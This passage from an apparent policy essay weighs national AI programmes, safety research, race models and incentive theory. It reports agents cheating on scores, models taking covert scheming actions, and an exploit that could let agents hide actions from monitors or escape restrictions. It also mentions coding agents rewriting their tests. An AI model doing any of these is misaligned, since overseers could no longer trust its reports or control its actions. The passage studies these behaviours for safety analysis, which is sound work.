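Safety work can also depend on capable models as tools. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods that repair known faults in other models. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules).

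For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent surveyed the literature, proposed a method and described it in a short paper. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, then posted the result for the other agents to build on. The rules barred agents from copying the behaviour of stronger models and from using the test data.

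A method's score on each benchmark, or standard test, was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60 to 80 out of 100 would score 0.5, because it gained half of the 40 points available. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. The evaluation also disqualified methods that significantly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

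For all ten faults, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

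In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

Some parts of this research need a capability programme more than others. The main experiments repaired open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the agents ran on a model that Anthropic has released. A university could repeat them with access to that model and some processors. The Opus 4.8 test needed an unreleased checkpoint (a copy of a model saved partway through its training), which only Anthropic could provide.

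The method also has limits that better access would not remove. Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. They can also repair only the faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues warned that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because dangerous faults may show up only when agents work for days, and such long runs are slow to test.

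### When a safety score measures capability

If safety and capability work are so closely connected, a programme can spend its safety money on capability and truthfully report better safety scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often this could happen. It compared the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. It then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between the models, and used that sum as each model's capability score. The sum accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models.

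They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. For n models without ties, this is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order in both rankings, except that the top two swap places, the correlation is 0.9, or 90 percent. A value near 100 percent means that more capable models nearly always score as safer, and a negative value means that they tend to score as less safe.

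| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
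| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability or the computing power used in training. A programme that promised Congress higher TruthfulQA scores could therefore deliver them by training a bigger model, but it could not expect a bigger model to reduce sycophancy or knowledge useful for weapons, because both tended to increase with capability.

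Small details of a measure can decide which group it falls into. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims 70 percent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of this for which lower is better, splits in its simplest form into two parts:

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The Brier score, on which lower is better, depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always claims 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always claims 99 percent confidence is overconfident, but it scores about 0.10. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 percent correlation between accuracy and results on the Brier score, and a 20.1 percent correlation between accuracy and results on a measure of calibration alone.

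A safety property may matter even if it improves with capability. For example, a system that misunderstands its instructions is dangerous, even though a more capable one will misunderstand them less often. Ren and colleagues would answer that capability work will fix such problems anyway, so safety researchers should spend their time on problems that persist or grow. That is a good rule for dividing a budget, but it doesn't show that work on misunderstood instructions is worthless.

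The correlations are also limited because they compare different models, while a safety method usually changes one model. Human feedback might make a given model more truthful even though capability explains most of the differences in truthfulness between models. Ren and colleagues counted GPQA, a set of hard science questions, as a safety benchmark because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI. GPQA tests scientific knowledge, so its 77.7 percent correlation is unsurprising and is little evidence of whether the supervision methods work. The 26 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

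Chen and colleagues avoided part of the problem two years later by measuring each method against the same starting model. But they disqualified only methods that reduced capability, so a method that raised a model's general ability, and its safety scores with it, would have passed.

None of this shows that safety engineers can work apart from capability developers. Sycophancy is statistically well separated from capability, but human feedback may encourage it because people often like to hear that they are right. The most direct remedy is to change the training. The correlations are more useful for auditing a programme than for organising it. An auditor can ask whether spending the same money on a larger training run would have raised a safety score just as much.

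### What outsiders have found

Organisations that do not build frontier models have often found serious faults in them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests developers' models, reported in 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested.

Apollo Research, a safety organisation, worked with OpenAI on tests for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports such behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The two organisations then trained versions of two OpenAI models to reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in one model, o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the other, though some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising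 that they were being tested. The tests worked on models from all three companies, but reducing the behaviour required retraining the model.

Outsiders can also find problems in the safeguards around a model. In the summer of 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to escape their restrictions and use all of a user's permissions. The two researchers did this without building any models, but they had access to OpenAI's internal code, its documents and some of its technical staff.

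### Sorting the work

Safety work therefore differs in what it needs from the builders.

| What the work needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| A place inside the capability effort | Designing graders, cleaning training tasks, choosing architectures that keep reasoning readable, pausing a run when a monitor raises an alarm |
| Access to models and records | Testing for deception, studying how training changes behaviour, searching for new repair methods, attacking a monitor to find its weaknesses |
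| Independence from the builders | Judging whether the evidence for safety is good enough, investigating accidents, confirming repairs, publishing bad results |

Safety work inside the capability effort has to keep pace with training. OpenAI evaluates how readable its models' reasoning is while it trains them, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A separate body could specify the review, but its staff could not redesign a grader within hours of a model finding a way to cheat. Outside researchers can do some of this work, however. Under an agreement of November 2026, researchers from the company Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help find faults, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

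Research that needs only good access to models can take place almost anywhere. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), which offers a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common, has authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood. A government could arrange such access on a larger scale. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes a research consortium under the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Companies would contribute models and computing credits in return for early access to the results and full rights to use them commercially. Those terms might attract companies to research on product reliability, but they are a weaker incentive to share a model whose faults could delay its release.

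Separation from developers can hinder even safety work that needs independence. Apollo has agreed to test four claims about OpenAI's models, including that training did not encourage them to subvert their developers' intentions. Testing that claim requires training data and checkpoints, which OpenAI has agreed to provide to a team of six over four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argued that this still falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

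Control over money and publication matters as much as access. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, which is also its business partner (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Apollo's terms let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

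A single safeguard may need all three kinds of work. OpenAI's engineers had to build its monitoring system into the company's own infrastructure, and METR and Redwood needed deep access to find its flaws. OpenAI has since told both organisations that it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither has verified the repairs.

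## Whether competition with a rival state helps or harms safety

Engineers who design graders or clean training tasks have to work where the training happens, but a private company could employ them. The case for putting them in a government programme that is also trying to beat a rival state is strategic. Supporters believe competition would give safety engineers a motive, time and money they would otherwise lack. Critics expect it to leave the engineers less time and to add a danger of war.

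The supporters' case has five premises:

1. A rival state will build very powerful AI whether or not one's own state does.
2. A system that does not obey is no asset, so a state that wants to win will want safety engineering.
3. The leading state can spend its lead on safety.
4. Competition wins public money that safety alone would not.
5. A single national programme ends the race among domestic companies.

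If the claim about the rival were the only true one, it would justify a programme with no safety engineers. The case that competing also makes the systems safer depends on the other four claims.

### A rival will build it anyway

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, treats the race with China as already under way. Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including researchers at leading AI companies, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They call Chinese laboratories genuine contenders even without espionage. They think Chinese infrastructure investments, worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars after adjusting for purchasing power, could be the first move in a nationally coordinated superintelligence strategy.

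Data centres have many uses, so the investments are weak evidence of such a strategy. A more serious objection is that an American programme could speed up Chinese progress and so help create the rival its supporters fear. Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, and that until someone secures them "there is no lead for us to lose". They describe a scenario in which China watches an American company approach superintelligence, copies what it needs, sabotages the company's work and has Chinese companies finish developing the technology.

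An American programme could also alarm China into racing. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, makes this argument in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The team expects other countries to see a US project as an attempt to build weapons that threaten them, and thinks China might respond by joining the race or threatening sabotage.

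Supporters can reply that a government programme would fix the theft problem, and that it can't wait for proof of Chinese intentions because secure facilities take years to build. This is a good argument for security, but much of it applies even without a programme. Harris and Harris themselves recommend measures that the United States could take immediately, whether or not it starts a programme.

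The premise is therefore too strong. China will very probably remain a capable competitor in AI, but nobody knows whether it would build superintelligence if the United States held back. A government has to decide based on how probable that is.

### A system that does not obey is no asset

Harris and Harris want a national project to develop an AI-powered "denial capability" against adversaries, though the details are redacted in the published report. They argue that this capability is "useless if it behaves unpredictably", or if it carries out instructions in ways that have severe side effects. For example, a cyberweapon is of little use to a general who can't tell which country's power grid it will disable. On this view, even a government that cares only about winning has a reason to pay for safety engineering.

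Competition with a rival gives a government a selfish reason to fix faults in its AI systems, but only the faults it can see. The programme will repair a weapon that hits the wrong target in one test out of three before anyone uses it, but it will mistake a system for an asset if the system obeys in every test and disobeys later. AI companies already have a similar incentive, since customers don't want products that ignore instructions, yet Harris and Harris accuse them of cutting corners on control.

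A government might also gamble knowingly. If it believed that its new system had an 80 percent chance of staying under control, and that defeat by its rival would be as bad as losing control, it would prefer the gamble to certain defeat. Harris and Harris leave room for this reasoning because they want the project to balance its confidence in control against "an imperative for speed", which means that a great enough need for speed can outweigh safety.

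A combined programme could close the gap with rules, for instance by requiring evidence of control before anyone uses a system, but the protection would then come from the rules rather than the competition. The desire to win will lead a programme to fund ordinary reliability, but it won't consistently lead it to fund protection against failures that are rare or appear only after deployment, which include the most dangerous ones.

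### The leader can spend its lead on safety

Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, has made the most prominent recent version of this argument. He told The Wall Street Journal that not being first increases the risks, particularly those from adversaries, and that "Being first will better enable us to address those risks" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*, 2026). Aschenbrenner's forecast relied on the same idea, that a lead gives more time for alignment work.

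A lead over a rival state can help safety by leaving time for tests. If two states are a week apart, either would fall behind, or further behind, by pausing for a month of tests, while a state that is a year ahead could run them and still lead. But a lead helps safety only if the leader gives up part of it for such tests, which a programme that stays twelve months ahead has not done.

The current administration wants to keep its lead, which President Trump estimated in September 2026 at about a year, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. He told industry executives later that month that "we're going to keep our lead", according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report on technology's*. Clayton has rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. He told CNBC that the government would treat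 AI as it had treated aviation, where it promoted "both aviation and safety at the same time", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The comparison is limited because aviation became safer partly through investigators learning from crashes, and a programme can't learn that way from a failure it can't reverse.

Trump's figure of a year is also an estimate, and MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains why a lead is difficult to measure. A developer can deliberately make a model underperform or lock its best abilities behind a password, and researchers have no general method for finding the upper limit of what a model can do. A programme that doesn't know whether it is twelve months ahead or three can't know how long it can delay without losing its lead.

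Even a real year might not be long enough. MIRI's team thinks that some safety problems could take years or decades to solve, and that a racing programme would solve only the easiest. Supporters can point out that many known faults take far less time, since the AI agents in the Anthropic experiment described above made progress on some within days. A lead of a few months would therefore be useful for repairing faults that are already measurable, but much less so if the programme first had to discover how to measure them.

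Whether a lead over a rival state improves safety depends on who can decide to use it for testing. A head of safety with the authority to stop work can use a month of the lead for tests. If she can only advise, the decision falls to the director, who will find it hard to give up time he has told the president he is protecting.

### Competition wins money

The US government funded the Manhattan Project and Apollo partly because of rivalry with other countries, and according to MIRI it was largely trying to gain or display dominance over them. No programme devoted only to AI safety has come near the scale of either. If a programme the size of Apollo cost $100 billion a year, even a 5 percent share would give safety engineers $5 billion a year, roughly what federal agencies have committed to the entire Genesis Mission.

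The US government already presents its AI work as a race for super intelligence. On the home page of its official site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it says of the race "We intend to win it" and presents the Genesis Mission as a flagship. But talk of a race does not guarantee funding. Congress rejected the White House's budget request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, though a frightening Chinese advance might make it more willing to provide money.

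The public supports AI safety more than the premise assumes. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI, and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Such opposition is a problem for any programme that needs many data centres. Support for guardrails doesn't show that voters would pay for a large research effort, because companies bear most of the cost of guardrails, while taxpayers would fund the research.

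A competitive programme could probably raise more money for safety than a safety programme could, and that money could pay for tests and researchers. But if Congress funds the programme to beat China, its director will struggle to justify six months without training anything new, even though safety sometimes requires such a pause.

### One programme ends the domestic race

Private companies also compete with each other, so one that delays a model for more tests may lose customers. A single national programme would remove that pressure, because no other domestic developer would gain from its delay. MIRI's team opposes a national project but concedes that centralising development could make it easier to slow or stop later, since the government would have fewer developers to coordinate.

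The race with the rival state would continue after a merger of American companies, and it may be more hostile than the race between those companies. A manager at one American company would rather have another American company build superintelligence than have China build it, and would probably take fewer risks to beat the American competitor. If a merger ends the mild rivalry at home but intensifies the foreign one, the result could be less safe.

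### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model for comparing the two effects. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first to finish matters. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

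Two more numbers describe the race:

- μ is the weight of capability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. At μ = 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point in a contest where skill can be worth ten, so skimping seldom decides the outcome. At μ = 1, dropping every precaution is worth as much as the whole range of skill.
- e is the enmity between teams. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins. At e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

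Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all have chosen the same s. One team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each time it wins in place of a rival, it gains se on average, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success by e. The benefit is εse/μ.
2. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The cost is ε/n.

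If the benefit is greater, every team cuts its safety further. They stop when the two are equal, which happens at

s = μ/(ne)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives a larger number. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety, and only their product matters.

With μ = 1, three teams and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 1/(3 × 0.5), or about 0.67, so the chance of a disaster is about 33 percent. If two of the teams merge and enmity stays at 0.5, safety rises to 1. But if the merger raises enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of a disaster rises to 50 percent. The merger leaves safety unchanged if it raises enmity to 0.75.

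Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With the same numbers, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What teams know | 3 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 63% | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 53% | 42% | 67% |

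Whatever the teams know, the merger in this example helps if hostility stays the same and does harm if hostility doubles. A national programme could easily do harm by raising hostility. If it takes in the American companies and announces that it exists to beat China, it reduces the number of teams but gives China a reason to fear the winner. Average hostility could rise even if no team became more hostile, because a merger at home removes the rivals that each team was least hostile to. The model doesn't cover that case, since it assumes equal hostility between all teams.

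On the other hand, enmity between the United States and China may already be close to 1. If it was 1 before the merger, going from three teams to two would raise safety from 0.33 to 0.5 when no team knows any team's capability. The domestic premise would then be correct, although half of all races would still end in disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman recommend encouraging teams to merge. They also list joint projects between groups or nations, shared discoveries and common aims as ways to reduce enmity. A merger between rivals reduces both the number of teams and the enmity between them. A merger on only one side of the rivalry reduces the number of teams but may not reduce enmity.

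The model also clarifies how a lead affects safety. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and if it is ahead by Δ it chooses a safety level of

Δ/e

again capped at 1. It can't safely choose more, because the second team could then cut its own precautions, overtake it and be better off for having done so. A lead of 0.3 supports a safety level of 0.6 when enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 when enmity is 1. A larger lead does buy safety, as Clayton and Aschenbrenner believe, and hostility raises the price. A programme that doubled its lead and doubled its rival's hostility would be no safer.

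Several of the model's assumptions favour one side of the debate or the other. It gives a merged team no more capability than either part had, although a national programme that pooled chips and researchers would probably have a larger lead, and so could take more precautions without falling behind. It also assumes that every precaution only slows a team down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested that teams will need to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world, which is close to Harris and Harris's argument about unpredictable weapons. The model also leaves out war, theft and sabotage, which favours the other side. Its percentages are illustrations, and the useful result is how the number of teams, their hostility and their lead trade off against one another.

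### Why winning could be dangerous too

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a broader case against racing. They accept two assumptions that supporters of a race need, and argue that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which would have to include the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation. The second is that states are well informed and put their own survival first.

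The first danger is war. A country that expects its rival to gain the power to disarm it has a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping the conflict would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which states that fell behind regularly turned to military conflict. The game is weak evidence about real governments because its players risked nothing by attacking, but real governments would still have an incentive to attack.

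They see only three ways for a state to avoid this danger:

- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, in which case they aren't racing and there is no reason to race them.
- It hides the project, which is unlikely to work for something that needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
- Its rivals think they can win, which requires a close race.

The risk of attack is a problem for any programme that hopes to use its lead for safety work. A lead large enough to allow long safety work is also large enough to frighten the rival into attacking, while one too small to provoke an attack leaves hardly any time. Espionage creates a similar dilemma, because the lead disappears if the rival can steal the programme's work, and the rival has more reason to use force if it can't.

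The second danger is loss of control. A system able to defeat every army would be the worst kind to lose control of, and Katzke and Futerman argue that it would also be unusually hard to control. If capabilities improved slowly, other states would have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very rapid jump in capability, perhaps because AI systems have taken over AI research. Such a jump would leave engineers little time to check whether their existing control methods still worked.

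The third danger is that the few people who controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.

The argument about control depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. If AI instead spreads through economies gradually, as Chessen and Martell expect, the danger of sudden war and sudden loss of control is much lower. But the case for a crash programme is then weaker too, because coming second would be a setback rather than a catastrophe. A supporter of racing therefore can't easily assume a decisive advantage to justify funding and then drop that assumption when discussing the risks.

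### A dilemma of trust

Supporters often grant that a race is dangerous but say it is unavoidable because each side will race whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers turn it into a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table uses their numbers, with the value to one's own state first in each pair and the value to its rival second.

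| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Own state holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Own state races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Their own table reverses the two unequal pairs. Read in the usual order, it gives 2 to a state that holds back alone. Holding back would then always be the better choice, which would contradict their explanation.

Each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival, which makes both holding back and both racing stable outcomes. Both states prefer to hold back together, but distrust prevents it. Inspections and monitoring could reduce that distrust.

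Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent, so with these numbers even poor monitoring would provide enough trust.

That result depends almost entirely on the value assigned to racing alone. If racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2, a state should hold back only if it is at least 50 percent sure that its rival will too. If it is worth 12, racing is better whatever the rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman chose a low value because they believe that a lone racer would still face war, loss of control and the collapse of its own institutions, but someone who doubts those dangers will choose a high one.

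Governments also act on the risks and benefits they perceive. According to Business Standard, Trump told reporters that he had no concern about AI causing human extinction and worried instead about the country's position if it didn't win. A president who thinks this way sees a large benefit in racing alone. Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states are well informed then fails where their argument most depends on it, although a serious accident or a convincing demonstration could change a president's mind.

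Monitoring may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They explain that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a weapon from civilian equipment and when the technology isn't used throughout the economy. They believe a superintelligence project would meet both conditions because it would need the very largest data centres. But companies already train commercial models in very large data centres, and an inspector who could see the building and its power supply might not be able to tell a commercial project from an attempt at superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use fewer chips.

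Monitoring could also make a race more dangerous if restraint failed. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take the fewest risks when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. But they also note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Inspectors would therefore do best to check whether a forbidden project exists, without revealing how capable each side's permitted systems are.

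US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). This would be a small step toward trust. It could stop each side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not show either side that the other was holding back.

### Sabotage instead of war

A rival state that fears an American AI project could sabotage it without a military attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicted that states would sabotage each other's attempts to gain a decisive lead, and called the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. For example, a state could break into the computers that run a training job and corrupt the results. The threat of sabotage might be enough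 to keep both sides moving slowly, even if neither carried it out.

If they are right, a national race programme would provoke attacks that defeat it. An American project may be especially exposed to them. Harris and Harris found that American data centres rely on Chinese-made components, many of which China could compromise for spying or sabotage, and that moving the supply chain to the United States would take years.

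The stand-off might not last, though. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* identifies a narrow range of security levels at which it could work. Projects would have to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, but open enough that each state's intelligence services could watch the others' projects and interfere. A state that noticed its rival pulling ahead might also choose a larger attack than it had planned.

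Harris and Harris want to end the stand-off on American terms by building a new data centre with security designed in from the start, closely tied to offensive operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. If both parts worked, China could no longer quietly sabotage the American project, while American sabotage of Chinese projects would continue. China could then accept defeat or use more open force, so the security that protects a programme against theft could also make war more likely.

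### Whether co-equal safety answers the objections

None of these critics was mainly concerned with a programme in which safety had equal standing with capability in goals, resources and authority. MIRI's US National Project scenario is a useful test of such a programme because *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists seven ways the scenario could fail. In this scenario, the US government takes increasing control of domestic AI development, tries to hold other countries back, and races to build systems far more capable than human experts. One possible aim is a military advantage large enough to control AI development everywhere. The table adds a judgment of what co-equal safety could do about each failure.

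| Failure | Would co-equal safety help? |
|---|---|
| The US lead is too small | No. Delays for safety would use up some of the lead. |
| Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states | In part. Safety staff could find and remove dangerous abilities, but preventing theft is a matter of security. |
| War or mutual sabotage | Very little. |
| Progress runs out of computing power or ideas | No. |
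| AI systems are misaligned | Yes, if the programme is willing to stop. |
| The project never gains a decisive advantage | No. |
| Someone uses the AI to seize power, or politics prevents its use | Very little. An obedient system would also obey someone who was seizing power. |

Giving safety equal standing with capability development clearly addresses one of the seven failures, which is among the most serious. MIRI's team divides this failure into two cases. In the first, alignment is easy but a rushed project fails anyway. A safety team that can move the deadline could prevent most such failures. In the second, alignment is too hard for anyone to solve in time. More money and staff won't be enough, and the programme is safe only if its safety leaders recognise the problem and can stop the work for years. Using the power to stop work is hardest to defend in this case, because a rival may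 continue its own programme.

MIRI's team also rates its scenarios for four kinds of risk. It gives a US National Project a high risk of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, and a low risk of misuse by terrorists and others. It rates the present arrangement, where companies build AI with little regulation, high for loss of control and misuse and medium for war and authoritarian rule. These are the judgments of a group that already considers both paths unacceptable. On these ratings, a national project would reduce misuse by limiting who has powerful systems, and making safety a co-equal goal could reduce the risk of losing control. But the added risk of war and authoritarian rule would remain, and it might outweigh both gains.

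Safety engineering can't do much about the danger of war because a rival fears an obedient American superintelligence at least as much as a disobedient one. From Beijing's point of view, a system that reliably follows orders from Washington is a better weapon. If American engineers announced that they had solved alignment, Chinese planners would have more reason to fear an attack, even though they could worry less about an accident.

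Good safety work could even make restraint harder to maintain, because the safer it is to build, the more assurance a state needs about its rival before it will refrain. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes China has a 20 percent chance of building one if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad. If the United States thinks only of its own survival, it will build, because 10 percent is less than 20. If inspections lowered the Chinese figure to 5 percent, it would hold back. But if better safety engineering then cut the chance of losing control to 2 percent, the same inspections would no longer be enough, because 2 percent is less than 5.

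The example does not support doing less safety work, because the chance of catastrophe still falls from 5 percent to 2 percent. But it leaves out the risk of war. If the decision to build also carried a 10 percent risk of war, the total risk would be 12 percent and building would be the worse choice. A government that counted only accidents would miss this, so a safety case that covers only the AI system's behaviour could give misleading support to a decision to race.

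Safety research can also weaken the incentive to race, because it finds dangers as well as repairing them. If a programme's engineers showed that their best model had deceived them and that they could not correct it, both governments would have less reason to race. MIRI's team lists demonstrations of misalignment and shared safety research among the things that might build trust between rivals. A programme with a strong safety staff would have more to share than one devoted only to capability. Evidence of danger is easier to share than methods of control, because a method that makes an AI system more obedient also makes it more useful to a rival's army.

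A rival probably cares more about what the programme tries to build than how carefully it builds it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that a national project would be safer if it aimed at a specific strategic capability instead of building superintelligence first and deciding later how to use it, because less capable systems are less likely to escape control. The choice of capability would also affect the risk of war. A system that finds and repairs weaknesses in American power grids would alarm China much less than one designed to disable Chinese missiles. Clear limits on the goal that outsiders could check would make the system easier for safety engineers to control and give a rival less reason to attack it.

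## What happens when one organisation must both build and keep safe

A programme with well-chosen limits on its goal still needs people who will respect those limits when a deadline approaches. The US government has several times asked one organisation both to produce something and to protect people from it, in nuclear power, offshore oil, spaceflight and naval propulsion. It later reorganised the first three agencies, two of them after fatal accidents. The fourth, which develops reactors for the Navy's ships, has kept both jobs since 1948 and is the best example for supporters of a combined mission.

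### Rewards for what managers can count

Economists have a general explanation for why such organisations neglect safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone with several duties when only some of them are easy to measure. One of their examples was a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her geography classes the answers to a state test to improve her rating, much as a coding agent may rewrite its tests.

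The head of an AI programme has the same problem. She can count capability milestones, such as finished training runs and benchmark scores, but not the accidents her safety engineers have prevented. Suppose a team willingly works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how it divides the time. The value of its week is its hours on capability multiplied by its hours on safety, so the week is worth nothing if the team skips either. The head asks for an even split, which gives 20 × 20, or 400.

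She then adds a bonus for each capability milestone. Only hours spent on capability now earn extra money, so the team moves all its time to capability and works ten more hours a week. Despite the extra hours, the value of its week falls to 50 × 0, or zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a general version of this. If one task is essential but nobody can measure it, and the worker can move effort freely between tasks, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even when the employer can measure the other task. They used the result to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can easily check the completion date, but not the builder's attention to detail.

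The collapse to zero requires engineers who would drop safety for any bonus at all, and many would not. In a milder version of the model, people put some effort into both tasks without extra pay, and each extra unit of capability work displaces k units of safety work. If the programme can measure capability perfectly, the best bonus for a unit of capability work is

a − kb

where a is what one more unit of capability work is worth to the programme, and b is the same for safety work. If both are worth 10 and k is 0.5, the bonus should be 5. If safety work is worth 20, there should be no bonus. If it is worth 30, the bonus should be −5, which is a penalty for hurrying. Errors in measuring capability bring the best bonus closer to zero.

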